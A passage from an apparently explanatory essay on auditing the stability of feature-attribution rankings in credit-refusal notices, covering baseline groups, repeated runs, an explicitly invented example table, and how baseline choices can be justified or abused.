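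5. Name the features that stay on the list, the ones that depend on the baseline and the ones that vary between repeats.
6. Intervene directly on any sensitive feature in the model, whatever its rank.

Fixing a baseline includes fixing which people belong to it. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* defines the near-passing group as people within a set distance of the cut-off. Rescaling the model's scores multiplies every attribution by the same number, which alone cannot change the ranking of the features. But rescaling can also change who falls within that distance, and the ranking can change when the baseline group does.

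To decide how much disagreement is too much, an auditor could adapt the definition in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. It sets a threshold for how different two explanations must be and a minimum probability that two runs will differ by more than that. For example, an auditor might count any change in the top four features as a difference and treat differences in more than 10% of pairs of explanations as a problem.

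As an invented example of the results, suppose a model has 12 features and the lender names four of them in each notice. The auditor explains one refusal five times with each of the commentary's comparison groups, and counts how often each feature is in the top four:

| Feature | Near-passing group | All applicants | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Stable core |
| Late payments | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Stable core |
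| Recent applications | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Depends on the baseline |
| Length of credit history | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Depends on the baseline |
| Loan amount | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Unsettled by noise |
| Income | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Unsettled by noise |

Top-4 lists from repeated runs with the same baseline group have an average overlap of 0.85. Lists from different groups average 0.62, which is clearly less but still well above the 0.33 expected from two random lists. The table is more useful than these averages because it shows which features account for the difference. More computation could settle where loan amount and income rank, but not where recent applications or length of credit history rank, because those ranks depend on which baseline group the reader wants to compare against.

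Five runs are weak evidence that a feature is stable. A feature that appears in the top four in only 70% of runs has a 17% chance of appearing there in all five. To be 95% confident that a feature makes the list in more than 90% of runs, an auditor needs to see it there in 29 runs in a row. If that takes too long, the statistical tests for the order of features can provide similar assurance with fewer runs.

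The same table for a large sample of applicants would show whether the problem is widespread. An auditor could report the share of refusals with no stable core, where the choice of comparison group matters most to the applicant.

### Baselines that an audit can leave out

Hardly any feature could meet a requirement to stay on the list under every possible baseline. A feature gets zero attribution when the baseline matches the applicant's value for it, so it drops off the list if enough other features have non-zero attributions to fill it. Adding baselines can shrink the stable core but never enlarge it, so a lender could discredit an audit by insisting on absurd baselines.

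A disagreement between rankings from two baselines matters when someone could reasonably have asked for either comparison. An all-zeros applicant, with no income and no credit history, may not resemble anyone who has ever applied. If credit use ranks first against both of the commentary's groups but tenth against all zeros, the lender has no reason to remove it from the notice.

The purpose of a notice can further narrow the choice of baseline. The near-passing group suits an applicant who wants to know what to improve, because its members show what was just good enough to pass. But a lender that compares the applicant only with all applicants still follows the commentary.

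Letting the auditor exclude baselines brings back some of the discretion that the procedure is meant to limit. An auditor could also choose nearly identical baselines, such as zeros and the mean for standardised data, and get agreement that looks impressive but is meaningless. If the auditor publishes the reasons for including or excluding each baseline, the lender, the applicant or a regulator can at least challenge the choice.

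Lenders could also tell applicants what they were compared with. Instead of "credit use", a notice could say "compared with applicants who just passed, you were using more of your available credit". This would add one line, and the applicant would know what the reason meant.
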